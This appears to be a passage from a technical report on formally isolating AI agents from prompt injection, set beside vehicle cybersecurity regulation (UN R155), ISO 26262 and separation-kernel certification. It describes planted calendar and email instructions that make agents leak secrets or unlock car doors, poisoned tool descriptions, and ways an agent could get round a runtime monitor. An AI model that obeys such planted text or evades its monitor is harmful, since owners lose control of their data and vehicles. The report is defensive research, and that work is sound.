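The overall result is also weaker evidence about the labels than it seems. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning in advance was enough to stop it. The other 47 tested the labels more directly, and Randori resisted the attack in 421 of 423 runs. Even for a model that resisted the attack in all of these runs, the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the true resistance rate extends down to 92.4%.

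For the guarantees to apply to a real agent, several things must be true:

- The developer has labelled every source of data correctly.
- Every tool that needs protection checks the labels of its inputs.
- For integrity, the agent's plan does not endorse anything an attacker can choose.
- The tools and data sources behave as the program represents them. In the benchmark, the researchers wrote simulated tools in the language itself, so they did not test this with a real bank.
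- The model's replies depend only on the conversation it receives and on chance. A model service with its own hidden memory could break this condition.

### Relative security and the fence theorem

Dongol studies agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted, and compares each with a reference agent. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak that the real agent has.

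A leak here means that an attacker can tell two possible secrets apart by sending the same content in both cases and receiving different messages back. If this works on the real agent, it must also work on the reference agent, though the attacker may send the reference agent different content.

If an attacker emails the meeting assistant an instruction to send its owner's calendar and the assistant obeys, it still counts as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine meeting request. If the attacker also asks for a password reset code and the assistant includes it, the assistant is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

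The definition can be too permissive. For example, a reference agent might tell the attacker only whether one guess at a secret is correct. The attacker could tell any two secrets apart with the right guess, so a real agent that revealed the whole secret at once would still count as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rules out this case, and the fence theorem holds under that version too.

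A fence is a monitor rule that, once the agent reads untrusted content, removes every tool a planted instruction could call. If the agent never gets those tools back, it is relatively secure for every plan. The monitor refuses each planted call without the attacker noticing, so the attacker sees exactly what the reference agent would have shown.

The rule has to take effect in time. In three of Dongol's examples, the plan itself gives up the tool for sending messages:

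| Example | Order of steps | What a planted instruction can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read email, read secret, give up tool | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read email, give up tool, read secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early fence | Give up tool, read email, read secret | Nothing |

The middle position can still be unsafe, even though the agent loses the tool before it reads the new secret. A planted instruction can act as soon as the email arrives, and the agent may already hold data from an earlier session.

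A fence also prevents the agent from replying to the email it has just read, but this does not violate relative security, because the reference agent has the same fence. A monitor that refused every call would also satisfy relative security.

Human approval can let the agent reply, but the protection depends on what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the monitor then permits the next message whatever it contains. A planted instruction makes the agent send private data as that message, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user approved. If the user approves the exact message, only approved messages go out, but someone who can measure their timing may still learn whether the private data happened to match the approved text.

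Dongol's examples also show that checking tools separately is not enough. An agent that summarises email is secure if it has only the inbox tool or only the tool for fetching web pages, but leaks if it has both.

The theorems depend on seven conditions:

| Condition | What could break it |
|---|---|
| A trusted program runs the plan, and the model cannot change it | The model rewrites the plan after reading an email |
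| The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The agent uses a browser that the monitor does not control |
| Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows it | An email service adds new messages automatically |
| The attacker cannot see refused calls | Refusals appear in a public log |
| The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Showing a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
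| A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | Long-term memory carries text into the next session |
| The attacker cannot write to sources that the agent trusts | The agent trusts a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations |

The fence theorem also assumes that each planted instruction leads to a single call, and that the model does not use a secret or the monitor's response to decide when to obey. The theorem might not cover a real model that tries again after a refusal.

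### Proof-Carrying Contracts and the isolation lemma

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an agent whose model can read anything and choose its own calls. The agent's users first write a contract that states formally what must remain true. The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock. It must supply a mathematical proof that each call respects the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof before running the call.

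Each tool has a model of its possible effects. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting in state s, might lead to state s′ at some point while it runs. Let C(s′) mean that s′ satisfies the contract. The agent has to prove that, for every s′:

D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

The agent may see only part of the current state, so the proof must hold for every permitted state that matches what it sees. The proof must also show that the tool's model covers the call. Otherwise, the statement could be true only because the model lists no effects.

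In one example, an agent arranges a trip under a contract that allows it to send the owner's passport only to the consulate. An email tells it to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, but the recipient is not approved, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the call. The Airlock does not need to detect that the email is an attack.

These proofs give little protection if the agent can bypass the Airlock. For example, an agent with its own payment credentials could exceed a budget while the Airlock's records still showed money left. Adding every possible unauthorised payment to the tools' models would not help, because the agent could no longer prove that any call stayed within the budget.

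The isolation lemma therefore makes three assumptions about the agent, which includes the language model, the code around it and any process they start:

- The agent can affect the world, the Airlock's records or a running tool only through calls that the Airlock has accepted.
- A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start of the call.
- What happens during the call does not depend on what the agent is computing.

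A sandbox could meet these conditions if it had no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network connection except to the model's provider, where the contract allows it.

For a given call, let E(agent) be the set of changes that could happen to the world and the records while the agent is running. Let E(none) be the same set with all the agent's processes switched off. The lemma shows that:

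E(agent) ⊆ E(none)

Engineers can therefore study a tool once, without any agent, and apply the results to every agent, including one that an attacker controls. This is a form of noninterference in which the agent can affect the world only through accepted calls. Ciliberto and colleagues also derive this property from conditions on single steps, much as Rushby does.

The lemma alone does not make an action safe. The full theorem guarantees that the intended protection holds in the real world from the start of the contract until it closes, but it needs six other assumptions. The table shows how each assumption could fail in a car whose contract requires the doors to stay locked overnight:

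| Assumption | Possible failure in the car |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The tools' models include every possible effect | A software update makes the departure tool unlock the doors |
| The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own routine keeps it there between calls | The doors are already unlocked when the contract starts |
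| The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Another program changes the call after the check |
| The records match the world | A faulty sensor reports that an open door is locked |
| The contract is strong enough for the intended protection | It covers the doors but not the windows |
| The agent is isolated | The agent can read the password for the car's phone app |

Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet evaluated how well the method works in practice. An agent may fail to find a proof for a safe action, or take so long that its information is out of date. They expect a request to take seconds to prepare, which would be far too slow for braking but may be acceptable for unlocking a door.

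### Harmful actions that leak nothing

Relative security covers leaks. Dongol excludes planted instructions that cause an action without leaking anything, poisoned tools, and agents whose model chooses every call. These exclusions matter for physical safety. For example, a relatively secure assistant could still let a burglar in by following instructions in a calendar invitation to open the windows, because doing so may reveal nothing to the attacker.

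The fence itself can still help. Its proof matches every run of the real agent with a reference run in which the same calls take effect. So if the fence removes the window tool and the theorem's other conditions hold, a planted instruction cannot open the windows. Relative security alone does not guarantee this protection, because the meeting assistant meets that definition and still obeys a planted instruction.

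The other two results cover more of these cases:

| Threat | LLMbda calculus | Proof-Carrying Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction to act, with no leak | Covered if the tool requires trusted inputs and the program has not endorsed the attacker's text | Covered if the action would break the contract |
| Poisoned tool description | Covered only if the description has an untrusted label | Covered if the resulting action would break the contract |
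| Tool whose code has unexpected effects | Not covered | Not covered, because the tool's model would be wrong |
| Model that chooses every call | Covered if the whole agent runs in the language | Covered |
| False information that the user asked the agent to use | Covered only by refusing true information from the same source too | Covered if the resulting action would break the contract |

In the Gemini windows attack, an LLMbda program could use labels to refuse to open the windows because the instruction came from a stranger's invitation. This would keep the decision under the owner's control. A contract could prevent a particular outcome by forbidding the agent to open the windows while nobody is home, and the Airlock would then refuse even if the owner had asked. An agent with dangerous tools could reasonably use both labels and contracts.

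If the owner has allowed the calendar to set departures, the label system accepts the 4:20 departure that results from the false 5:00 appointment. A contract, by contrast, could forbid running a petrol engine in a closed garage, which would prevent the most dangerous result whether or not the appointment was real. The Airlock would need a reliable garage-door sensor, and an attacker could still waste an electric car's charge.

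None of the three results guarantees that the agent will take an action that safety requires. Untrusted text may make an LLMbda program stop, a fence may remove a tool the agent needs, and an agent under a contract may never find a proof. In the greenhouse, an attacker could let the plants freeze just by stopping the agent.

Proof-Carrying Contracts offer a partial remedy, because the Airlock's own routine can make corrections between the agent's calls. A contract could require the greenhouse to stay above 5 degrees and have that routine turn on the heating when the temperature nears the limit. Someone would have to prove in advance that the routine works, using a realistic model of how quickly the greenhouse cools and how much heat the heater can supply.

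## How UN Regulation No. 155 approves a whole vehicle

Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer gives documents and test results to a government authority, which decides whether the manufacturer has found the vehicle's cybersecurity risks and dealt with them adequately. The authority does not require a mathematical proof that the vehicle is secure. The assessment covers the whole vehicle, so the manufacturer cannot exclude the entertainment system by arguing that it plays no part in driving.

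### Two assessments

The current text of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the authority to assess both the company and the vehicle.

The company must have a cyber security management system, which is the set of processes and responsibilities it uses to find and treat risks to its vehicles. The system must cover each vehicle type from development and production until no vehicle of that type is still in use. It includes testing, monitoring for new attacks and managing risks from contracted suppliers. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

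The authority then assesses each vehicle type. Vehicles of one type share a designation and the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces. The manufacturer needs a valid certificate to get a new type approved. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority may also withdraw the vehicle approvals that depend on it.

Assessing the company as well as the car makes sense for cybersecurity because someone may find a new way to attack a car's software years after it leaves the factory. A car's crash protection changes little in that time.

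### Components, connections and aftermarket software

Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to assess the vehicle as a whole. The manufacturer must identify the vehicle's critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers the individual elements and how they interact with one another and with external systems.

The UN has published an interpretation document to help authorities apply the regulation. Italy's transport ministry, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili (2022), reproduces much of it in a guide also titled *UN Regulation No. 155*. Under that interpretation, critical elements can include gateways, parts that provide connectivity, and parts that contribute to safety. A manufacturer must also consider a vehicle's interactions with other systems when assessing it. For a head unit, it would have to examine the unit, the messages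 it can send to other control units, and its links to phones and servers.

Paragraph 7.3.5 covers any environment in the vehicle dedicated to aftermarket software, services or data, such as a part of the head unit that runs downloaded apps. The manufacturer must secure it with "appropriate and proportionate measures" and be able to justify them.

Annex 5 lists threats that every risk assessment has to consider, and matches them with mitigations. Part B of the annex contains the mitigations for the vehicle itself. These entries matter most for peripheral integrations:

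| Entry | Threat | Mitigation in Part B |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1 | Malicious messages inside the vehicle, such as on the CAN bus | Consider measures to detect them |
| 11.3 | Malicious diagnostic messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| 12 | Tampering with software updates | Use secure update procedures |
| 17 | Attacks through third-party software, such as entertainment applications | Assess and authenticate software, protect its integrity, and limit the risk from third-party software |
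| 18 | Attacks through devices connected to USB, diagnostic or other ports | Apply security controls to external interfaces |
| 28.1 | Software bugs | Follow best practices and test with adequate coverage |
| 29.1 | Unnecessary internet ports left open | Follow best practices |
| 29.2 | Getting around network separation, for example through an unprotected gateway | Follow best practices for development, system design and integration |

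The annex covers the main weaknesses that researchers exploited in the Jeep and the Leaf. The Jeep's exposed service resembles entry 29.1, and its replaceable chip software falls under entry 12. Entry 28.1 covers the Leaf's memory errors, and entries 11.3 and 29.2 cover the diagnostic commands that its gateway let through.

A manufacturer working through the list would have had to consider all of these, but the list does not specify how strong each defence must be. The Leaf had a gateway with a whitelist, so an assessor who checked only that a gateway existed would have found nothing wrong.

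### No clause requires separate networks

No clause in the regulation requires manufacturers to put the entertainment system and the brakes on physically separate networks, although many people think one does. Entry 29.2 comes closest. It lists circumventing network separation as a threat, but doesn't specify which networks manufacturers must separate or how.

Paragraph 7.3.4 requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against the risks found in its own assessment, using proportionate mitigations. It must use the relevant mitigations in Annex 5, and find another if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. Under the UN's interpretation, a manufacturer may argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation. Any remaining risk should be within limits the manufacturer has set for itself.

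Separation may still be necessary in a particular car. If a manufacturer finds that a compromised head unit could send commands to the brakes, and adds a gateway to block them, it must document the gateway, test it and keep checking that it works. Another manufacturer could run infotainment and brake control on one computer, separate them in software, and argue that this is enough. Two approved cars can therefore have very different internal barriers.

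The interpretation document allows alternative mitigations so that manufacturers can adopt new defences. A rule requiring separate networks might also suit newer cars badly, since electronic designs are becoming more centralised, according to the market research company S&P Global Mobility.

### What the authority checks

The authority reviews the manufacturer's risk assessment, design measures, test results and information from suppliers. It also checks that the manufacturer can detect attacks and record enough data to investigate them.

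It then tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The authority tests only a sample of them, concentrating on risks that the assessment rated as high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer:

- did not carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, including all the threats in Annex 5
- did not protect the vehicle against the risks it identified
- did not secure an environment provided for aftermarket software
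- did not test its security measures sufficiently before approval
- did not provide enough information for the authority to judge the vehicle

The Italian ministry's guide shows how much work this can involve. Its timetable allows up to 21 days for assessing the company and 17 for a vehicle type, including two days for repeating tests on the vehicle. Assessors give each requirement a score of 0, 1 or 2. A vehicle type passes if it has no zeros, its average score is at least 1.7, and the repeated tests are satisfactory. There are eight requirements, so a vehicle can pass with two scores of 1:

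(6 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 1.75

With three, it fails:

(5 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 8 ≈ 1.63

Two days may be enough to confirm that a documented defence works, but probably not to find a flaw like the one in the Leaf's second chip. Valasek and Miller spent several weeks studying the Jeep's equivalent. The authority therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's own testing to find unknown flaws.

### How ISO/SAE 21434 fits in

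The regulation states what a manufacturer must demonstrate but gives little detail on how to do the engineering. Much of that detail is in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard whose risk-scoring method Nassi and colleagues adapted for AI assistants. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard.

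For example, a manufacturer can use the standard's threat analysis methods to support the risk assessment in paragraph 7.3.3, and the standard's clause on distributed work to divide security responsibilities with its suppliers. The Italian procedure does not require a certificate of compliance with any such standard, and having one does not replace the authority's judgement of the vehicle.

### Changes and reports after approval

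Paragraph 8 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance or the documents required for approval. The authority can then either accept that the modified vehicle still complies, or assess it further and require more tests.

Suppose an update lets a voice assistant open the glovebox when it could previously only set a route. The approval documents have to describe how systems relevant to cybersecurity interact, so if the update creates a new connection between such systems, the manufacturer would probably have to report it, even if opening the glovebox is harmless.

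At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that its mitigations still work. The authority can require the manufacturer to correct defences that no longer work, and may withdraw the company's certificate if its reports or response are inadequate. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for repairing a newly discovered flaw, and requires only that the company's processes ensure a response "within a reasonable timeframe".

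### When the regulation applies

The regulation took effect in January 2021, but its requirements become compulsory only where national or EU law makes them so. Medam (2026), in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*, sets out how EU law applies it to different vehicles. Together with the Vehicle Certification Agency's guide, this gives the following dates:

| Vehicles in the EU | New types | Existing types |
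|---|---|---|
| Cars, vans, lorries and buses | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Cars and vans made in small series | 6 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Motorcycles and other light vehicles | 11 December 2027 | 11 June 2029 |
| Trailers | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |

The entry for trailers follows Medam's reading of the law. A manufacturer can have a trailer approved under the regulation, but the EU table of compulsory dates has no date for trailers.

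The EU deadlines did not apply to sales in Britain. Autocar's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* (2024) reports that Porsche kept selling models in Britain that it was withdrawing from the EU. The United States relies on NHTSA's voluntary guidance, and by 2022 China was developing a national standard based on the UN regulation.

### Evidence of its effect

The regulation's clearest effect so far is that manufacturers have withdrawn older models from Europe. In July 2024, S&P Global Mobility examined nine models that news reports had linked to the regulation and confirmed the link for five: Porsche's Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan, and Audi's R8 and TT. It estimated that making an existing design comply could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features.

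DispatchLIVE (2024) reports that Porsche would have had to redevelop its cars' electrical architecture, which the company considered too expensive and time-consuming. However, for types first approved before July 2024, the regulation let a manufacturer use a different mitigation if one in Annex 5 was technically infeasible, so it did not ban old designs outright.

Other rules may also have contributed to the withdrawals. A Porsche spokesperson quoted by Carscoops blamed the EU's General Safety Regulation "including cybersecurity" for the withdrawal of the 718. The withdrawals show that regulation changed what manufacturers were willing to sell, but they are weak evidence that the cars now on sale are harder to attack.

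Refused approvals would be more direct evidence of strict enforcement, but they are hard to count. Authorities must notify one another when they refuse a vehicle, but the regulation does not require them to tell the public. A manufacturer may also fix a problem during the assessment, so even a complete list of refusals would miss some of the regulation's effect.

Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025), in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, tested a Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck inside a tent that blocked outside radio signals. They found that a fake mobile base station could capture the cars' connection and cut off access to software updates. In one test, the car stayed on a network that carried no data instead of switching to Wi-Fi.

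Bitsikas and colleagues argue that these weaknesses conflict with the regulation's requirements on secure communication and resistance to denial-of-service attacks, but they acknowledge that such problems are "not always direct non-conformance". They tested American cars built in 2024, so the results do not show that an authority approved a vehicle with these flaws. The Leaf attack doesn't test the regulation either, because that car dates from 2020.

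The regulation requires proportionate protection against risks the manufacturer could identify, and no assessment can find every bug, so even a serious flaw in an approved car would not prove that the authority had made a mistake. A flaw would be more troubling if the manufacturer had ignored a threat listed in Annex 5, or had known about the flaw and failed to respond.

### Criticisms and proposed changes

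China objected in 2022 that the regulation lacked criteria for passing or failing a vehicle. The responsible UN working party responded by arranging a technical workshop, according to *Proposal for recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The regulation requires authorities to share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels with one another before first granting an approval.

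These measures can make decisions more consistent, and Italy's scoring system gives assessors a definite pass mark. But they still have to judge whether a gateway, for example, deserves a 1 or a 2. More detailed technical criteria would reduce this uncertainty but could tie manufacturers to defences that become outdated.

Approval also depends heavily on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A manufacturer that underestimates a risk may choose a weak defence, and the authority may be less likely to test it. Annex 5 provides some protection, because the manufacturer must consider every threat listed there. The authority can also test measures against risks that the manufacturer rated as low, but it needs enough time and expertise to know which ratings to question.

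Different authorities may assess the company and the vehicle, which can make it harder for either authority to get a complete view. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority assess both. According to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, an earlier response to the idea warned of major consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, and suggested that authorities share information better as a short-term alternative.

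Products that owners add to their cars are another gap, because the regulation approves vehicle types, not separate components. For example, Entry 18 requires the car's manufacturer to protect the diagnostic port, but the regulation places no duty on companies that make trackers for it. Medam classified 75 products from hacking contests and vulnerability records, including chargers, trackers and entertainment units. At least 28 could read from or act on a vehicle, though no vehicle manufacturer's risk assessment covered their makers.

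One GPS tracker in the study, the MiCODUS MV720, could remotely cut a car's fuel supply and had a master password built into its software. The car's manufacturer must monitor for threats to its vehicles, but Medam found no law requiring an independent device maker to tell the manufacturer about a flaw.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly fills this gap. Since September 2026, makers of many connected products have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours. They must report to cybersecurity authorities and inform affected users, but they do not have to inform the car's manufacturer.

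The UK has proposed extending Regulation No. 155 so that authorities could approve components separately, which could bring some accessory makers into the system. Authorities would then approve the components' installation in a vehicle, because approving a component alone would not show what it could do once connected to a particular car.

A May 2026 proposal would exempt added equipment from further assessment if it posed negligible cybersecurity risk, connected only through an approved interface and did not affect the manufacturer's management system. It would also exempt unmodified household or business equipment that connected only for power and met the applicable cybersecurity rules. Van converters could then avoid reassessing a vehicle for every appliance they install, but the safety of the exemption would depend on how well the approved interface limits what the equipment can do.

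GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports that in September the working party adopted a draft supplement to clarify the regulation's scope, for a vote in March 2027. The working party also adopted guidance on modified vehicles. Under the version of the guidance submitted in July, changes relevant to cybersecurity would need a new approval unless the manufacturer provided clear evidence that the original approval remained valid.

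The UK has also raised the risk from companies that operate fleets of automated vehicles. The regulation covers risks from suppliers, but a fleet operator is a customer. An attacker who compromised an operator's computers might send unauthorised requests to its vehicles, so the UK wants manufacturers to assess this risk and tell operators what security they need.

The regulation expects a manufacturer to keep monitoring a vehicle type until the last one is off the road. Germany has questioned the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and asked what happens to vehicle safety if the manufacturer goes out of business, which would leave it unable to monitor attacks or issue updates.

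## What a certificate of isolation for an AI agent would have to show

Approval under Regulation No. 155 does not certify that one part of a vehicle is isolated from another, but two older practices deal with isolation directly. Car engineers use ISO 26262, a standard on accidental faults, to show that software of differing importance can safely share a computer. Government agencies evaluate separation kernels, small operating systems that divide one computer into isolated parts.

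### Freedom from interference

One chip in a car may run both the dashboard display and a function that affects braking. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy for Next-Generation Heterogeneous* (2026) gives the general rule for safety functions that share hardware. Engineers must treat them all as having the highest safety level among them, unless they can show that the functions are independent in memory and timing and that any breach of that independence can be controlled.

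ISO 26262 calls the required property freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element cannot make another fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement. The property has a direction, so the brakes can be free from interference by the display even if a brake fault would blank the display. According to TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), the standard covers interference through timing and execution, memory, and the exchange of information.

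Engineers usually separate the functions with memory-protection hardware and fixed schedules for processor time. They then inject faults into one function and check that the other keeps working. They also do a dependent failure analysis, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes as a search for any single event or cause that could bypass the separation. For example, two programs with separate memory may still share a cache, which can let one slow the other down.

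The definition fits AI agents badly because it depends on something failing. In *A question about ISO26262*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Haworth (2017) suggested that the wording might not say quite what its writers intended. Drew replied with the example of a component that floods another with messages while still doing its own job, and wrote that anyone who refused to fix that because nothing had technically failed had bigger problems than the wording.

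An attacker can compromise an agent through a component that is working correctly. For example, a calendar connector might accurately return a malicious invitation that causes the agent to unlock a car's doors. An assessor who looked only for failures could find nothing wrong with the connector. A certificate for an agent should therefore cover any influence of one component on another, whether or not either has failed.

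ISO 26262 also deals with accidental faults, whereas an attacker may search for the one malformed message that gets through. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) points out that safety and security can require different things of the same barrier. Safety requires that one program not use up processor time that another needs, while security requires that it not even be able to detect when the other is using the processor.

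### How separation kernels fared

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A laboratory examines the product against a list of requirements, and a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how much evidence the developer had to supply.

In 2007 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published requirements for separation kernels that would face highly capable attackers. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues) reports that the requirements took four years to write. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B was the first product to pass. The company announced in August 2005 that the evaluation was under way (Green Hills Software, 2005), and the NSA finished its own attack tests in August 2008, so the process took at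 least three years.

The requirements included mathematical proofs of the security policies, a formal demonstration that the code matched the design, tests of every required function, and attacks by the NSA (Green Hills Software, 2008). NIAP, the US body that oversees such evaluations, reports in *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) that no guidance existed for many of the requirements, so the laboratory had to develop much of its own method as it went along.

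The NSA's testers concluded that the kernel could resist a highly capable attacker, but their result covered only one version of the software on one processor and one circuit board. It also assumed that a trained and trusted person would write the configuration file, which determines which parts may communicate. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that leaving this policy to an outside file may weaken the argument for the product's security, since the kernel's evaluators cannot know whether a later customer's file will be correct.

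Customers also had to use the kernel sensibly. NSA's *IA Guidance Executive Summary* (2009) covers four ways of building a system on a separation kernel. The agency gave detailed security advice for three of them but recommended a different architecture in place of the fourth, because no reasonable advice would have given it enough protection.

The NSA withdrew its requirements in 2011. The agency's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to difficulties with cost, complexity, scalability and keeping the assurance up to date when the requirements were applied to complex commodity computers. The agency also warned that meeting the requirements did not by itself give enough confidence in a larger system containing the kernel.

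Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, still certifies separation kernels, though at lower levels. It certified PikeOS at EAL5 with some additions (BSI, 2022), and the next year it issued a separate certificate for the same version on one family of processors. In April 2026 it certified L4Re, a kernel based on open-source software. The table compares L4Re's evaluation, as described by BSI (2026), with the 2008 evaluation.

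| | INTEGRITY-178B, 2008 | L4Re, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | "High Robustness" under the NSA's requirements | EAL4 with additions |
| Mathematical proof | Required | Not required at this level |
| Developer's tests | Automated tests of every instruction and branch | More than 4,500 automated tests, of which evaluators studied 288 closely |
| Attack tests | By the NSA, simulating a highly capable attacker | By the laboratory, mainly on error handling and malformed input |
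| Hardware | One processor on one circuit board | Many Intel processors and one ARM processor |
| Left to the customer | Correct configuration, trustworthy staff, physical security | Sound hardware, trustworthy staff, physical security, building the kernel into a product |

These evaluations are good evidence that a laboratory can certify the isolation of code. They also suggest that the kernel may be the easiest part to certify, because isolation also depends heavily on the configuration and the product around it. An agent adds a model that reads text from several isolated parts at once, which neither evaluation had to cover.

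### An assurance case for the car assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) propose a pattern for language models that help control cars in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. The pattern starts with a claim about the feature that uses the model in a particular vehicle and setting, then takes one hazardous event, late steering in their example. They consider two causes of the event, slow responses and a model that does not do what people intend. For each cause, they set out narrower claims about choosing, evaluating and monitoring the model.

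Feakins and colleagues could not complete the argument. They tested four models with 30 spoken commands each, using open-source software that turns speech into driving actions. One model refused when the driver said "Stop here please", and another took up to 105 seconds to respond. The models are now old and the test was small, but it was meant only to show that such failures can happen. They also left the claim about a safety monitor incomplete, because it was unclear how one would work. A carmaker that buys a model from an AI company has little control over how that company trained it, so evidence about the model will probably remain hard to get.

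The pattern can be adapted to isolation. The hazardous event becomes an attacker unlocking the car through its owner's calendar, and the causes become the routes by which calendar content could reach the locks. The claims about choosing and evaluating the model can be dropped if an attacker is assumed to control everything the model proposes.

Suppose the assistant that reads the calendar, sets a departure and preheats the cabin follows these rules:

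- Any session that loads the calendar connector starts without the unlock tool and never gets it back.
- A session that has the unlock tool cannot load memories from a session that had the calendar.
- The calendar can supply only a start time, in a fixed format.
- The runtime monitor accepts departures only between 6:00 and 22:00, and allows at most 15 minutes of preheating a day.

The owner can still unlock the car with a key, or by asking the assistant in a session without the calendar, but can no longer have the assistant unlock it whenever the calendar shows that a garage is collecting it.

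**The unlock claim** is that no calendar content can cause the assistant to unlock the car, through any tool. Let U(r, c) be the unlocking that the assistant carries out when the owner makes requests r and the calendar contains c. Then for any two calendars c and c′:

U(r, c) = U(r, c′)

This is noninterference applied to one input and one effect. The owner's requests are the same on both sides of the comparison, so the claim doesn't cover an owner who reads a false invitation and then decides to unlock the car.

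**The limits claim** is that, whatever the calendar contains, every departure time d and each day's total preheating h satisfy:

6:00 ≤ d ≤ 22:00 and h ≤ 15 minutes

The false 5:00 appointment would produce a 4:20 departure, which the monitor would refuse. A false 7:00 appointment would produce a 6:20 departure, which it would accept. The claim limits the harm from false information but does not make the information true. The daily total matters because an attacker could otherwise add 20 appointments and get 20 permitted periods of preheating, or five hours in all.

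| | Unlock claim | Limits claim |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | List every route to the locks, including the phone app and the departure tool's optional settings | List every tool that accepts a value from the calendar |
| Proof | No sequence of calls lets a calendar session use the unlock tool | The monitor rejects every time outside the range and every request above the daily total |
| Adversarial testing | Let testers choose both the calendar's text and the model's calls | Try malformed times, changes of time zone and repeated requests |
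| Checks on the running car | Compare the installed monitor and tools with the approved versions, and match each unlocking in the door controller's log to a permitted request | Compare the limits in force with the approved ones, and the departures set with the monitor's log |
| What would defeat it | A departure tool that also unlocks the doors, a memory that crosses between sessions, or a connector with its own password for the car | A tool that reads the time in another time zone, a counter that resets when the car restarts, or an unlisted tool that also starts the heating |

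The tests are much more useful if testers can write the model's calls themselves, because if they still can't get past the monitor, the result doesn't depend on which model the car uses. When testers attack only through a real model, a good result may just mean that the model ignored the planted text, which the next model might follow. The tests still can't try everything, so their main use is to find mistakes in the monitor's code and gaps in the list of routes.

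Removing the unlock tool at the start of the session also protects against poisoned tool descriptions, which the model reads before it reads any appointment.

The argument still depends on conditions that nobody can prove. Ciliberto and colleagues sort the conditions in an assurance case by whether the parties prove them, make a named party responsible for them, reduce the risk that they fail, or accept that risk. In the car, a proof could cover the monitor's rules. The carmaker could take responsibility for ensuring that the locks accept commands only from approved sources. Testing each new version of the departure tool would reduce the risk of unexpected effects, and the owner could accept the risk of a false appointment within the permitted hours.

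Naming a responsible party does not show that the condition holds. If the carmaker promises that no connector has a password for the car, an assessor should still ask to see the list of accounts.

### Recertification when something changes every week

An agent's model, prompts and connectors can change in a week, unlike a car's braking hardware, which may stay the same for years. A certificate of isolation therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes invalidate it.

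#### Approving every change

The simplest rule is to repeat the approval whenever anything changes. The BSI's certificates come close to this, since each applies only to the version the laboratory evaluated. The BSI can extend a certificate to a changed version after further review, and it reused earlier results when it recertified L4Re.

For an agent, this rule would soon become unworkable. In PromptArmor's study of connectors, 37% changed within about six weeks. If an agent had ten connectors and each changed independently at that rate, the chance that none of them changed in six weeks would be:

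0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1%

Many of those changes would be harmless, but someone would have to examine them to find out. Changes to the model and prompts would add to the work.

#### Certifying only the monitor and its interface

A separation kernel's certificate stays valid when the customer changes the programs that run on it. A certificate for an agent could likewise cover only the runtime monitor and the interface that passes calls to it. The monitor is also much smaller than the rest of the agent. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), which considers a similar separation program for cars, notes that a small code base should in theory make certification easier.

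The configuration would still be a weak point. The original version of the NSA's requirements offers a partial remedy, because it checked every flow of information against two lists:

allowed(s, r, m) = [(s, r, m) ∈ S2R] and [(p(s), p(r), m) ∈ P2P]

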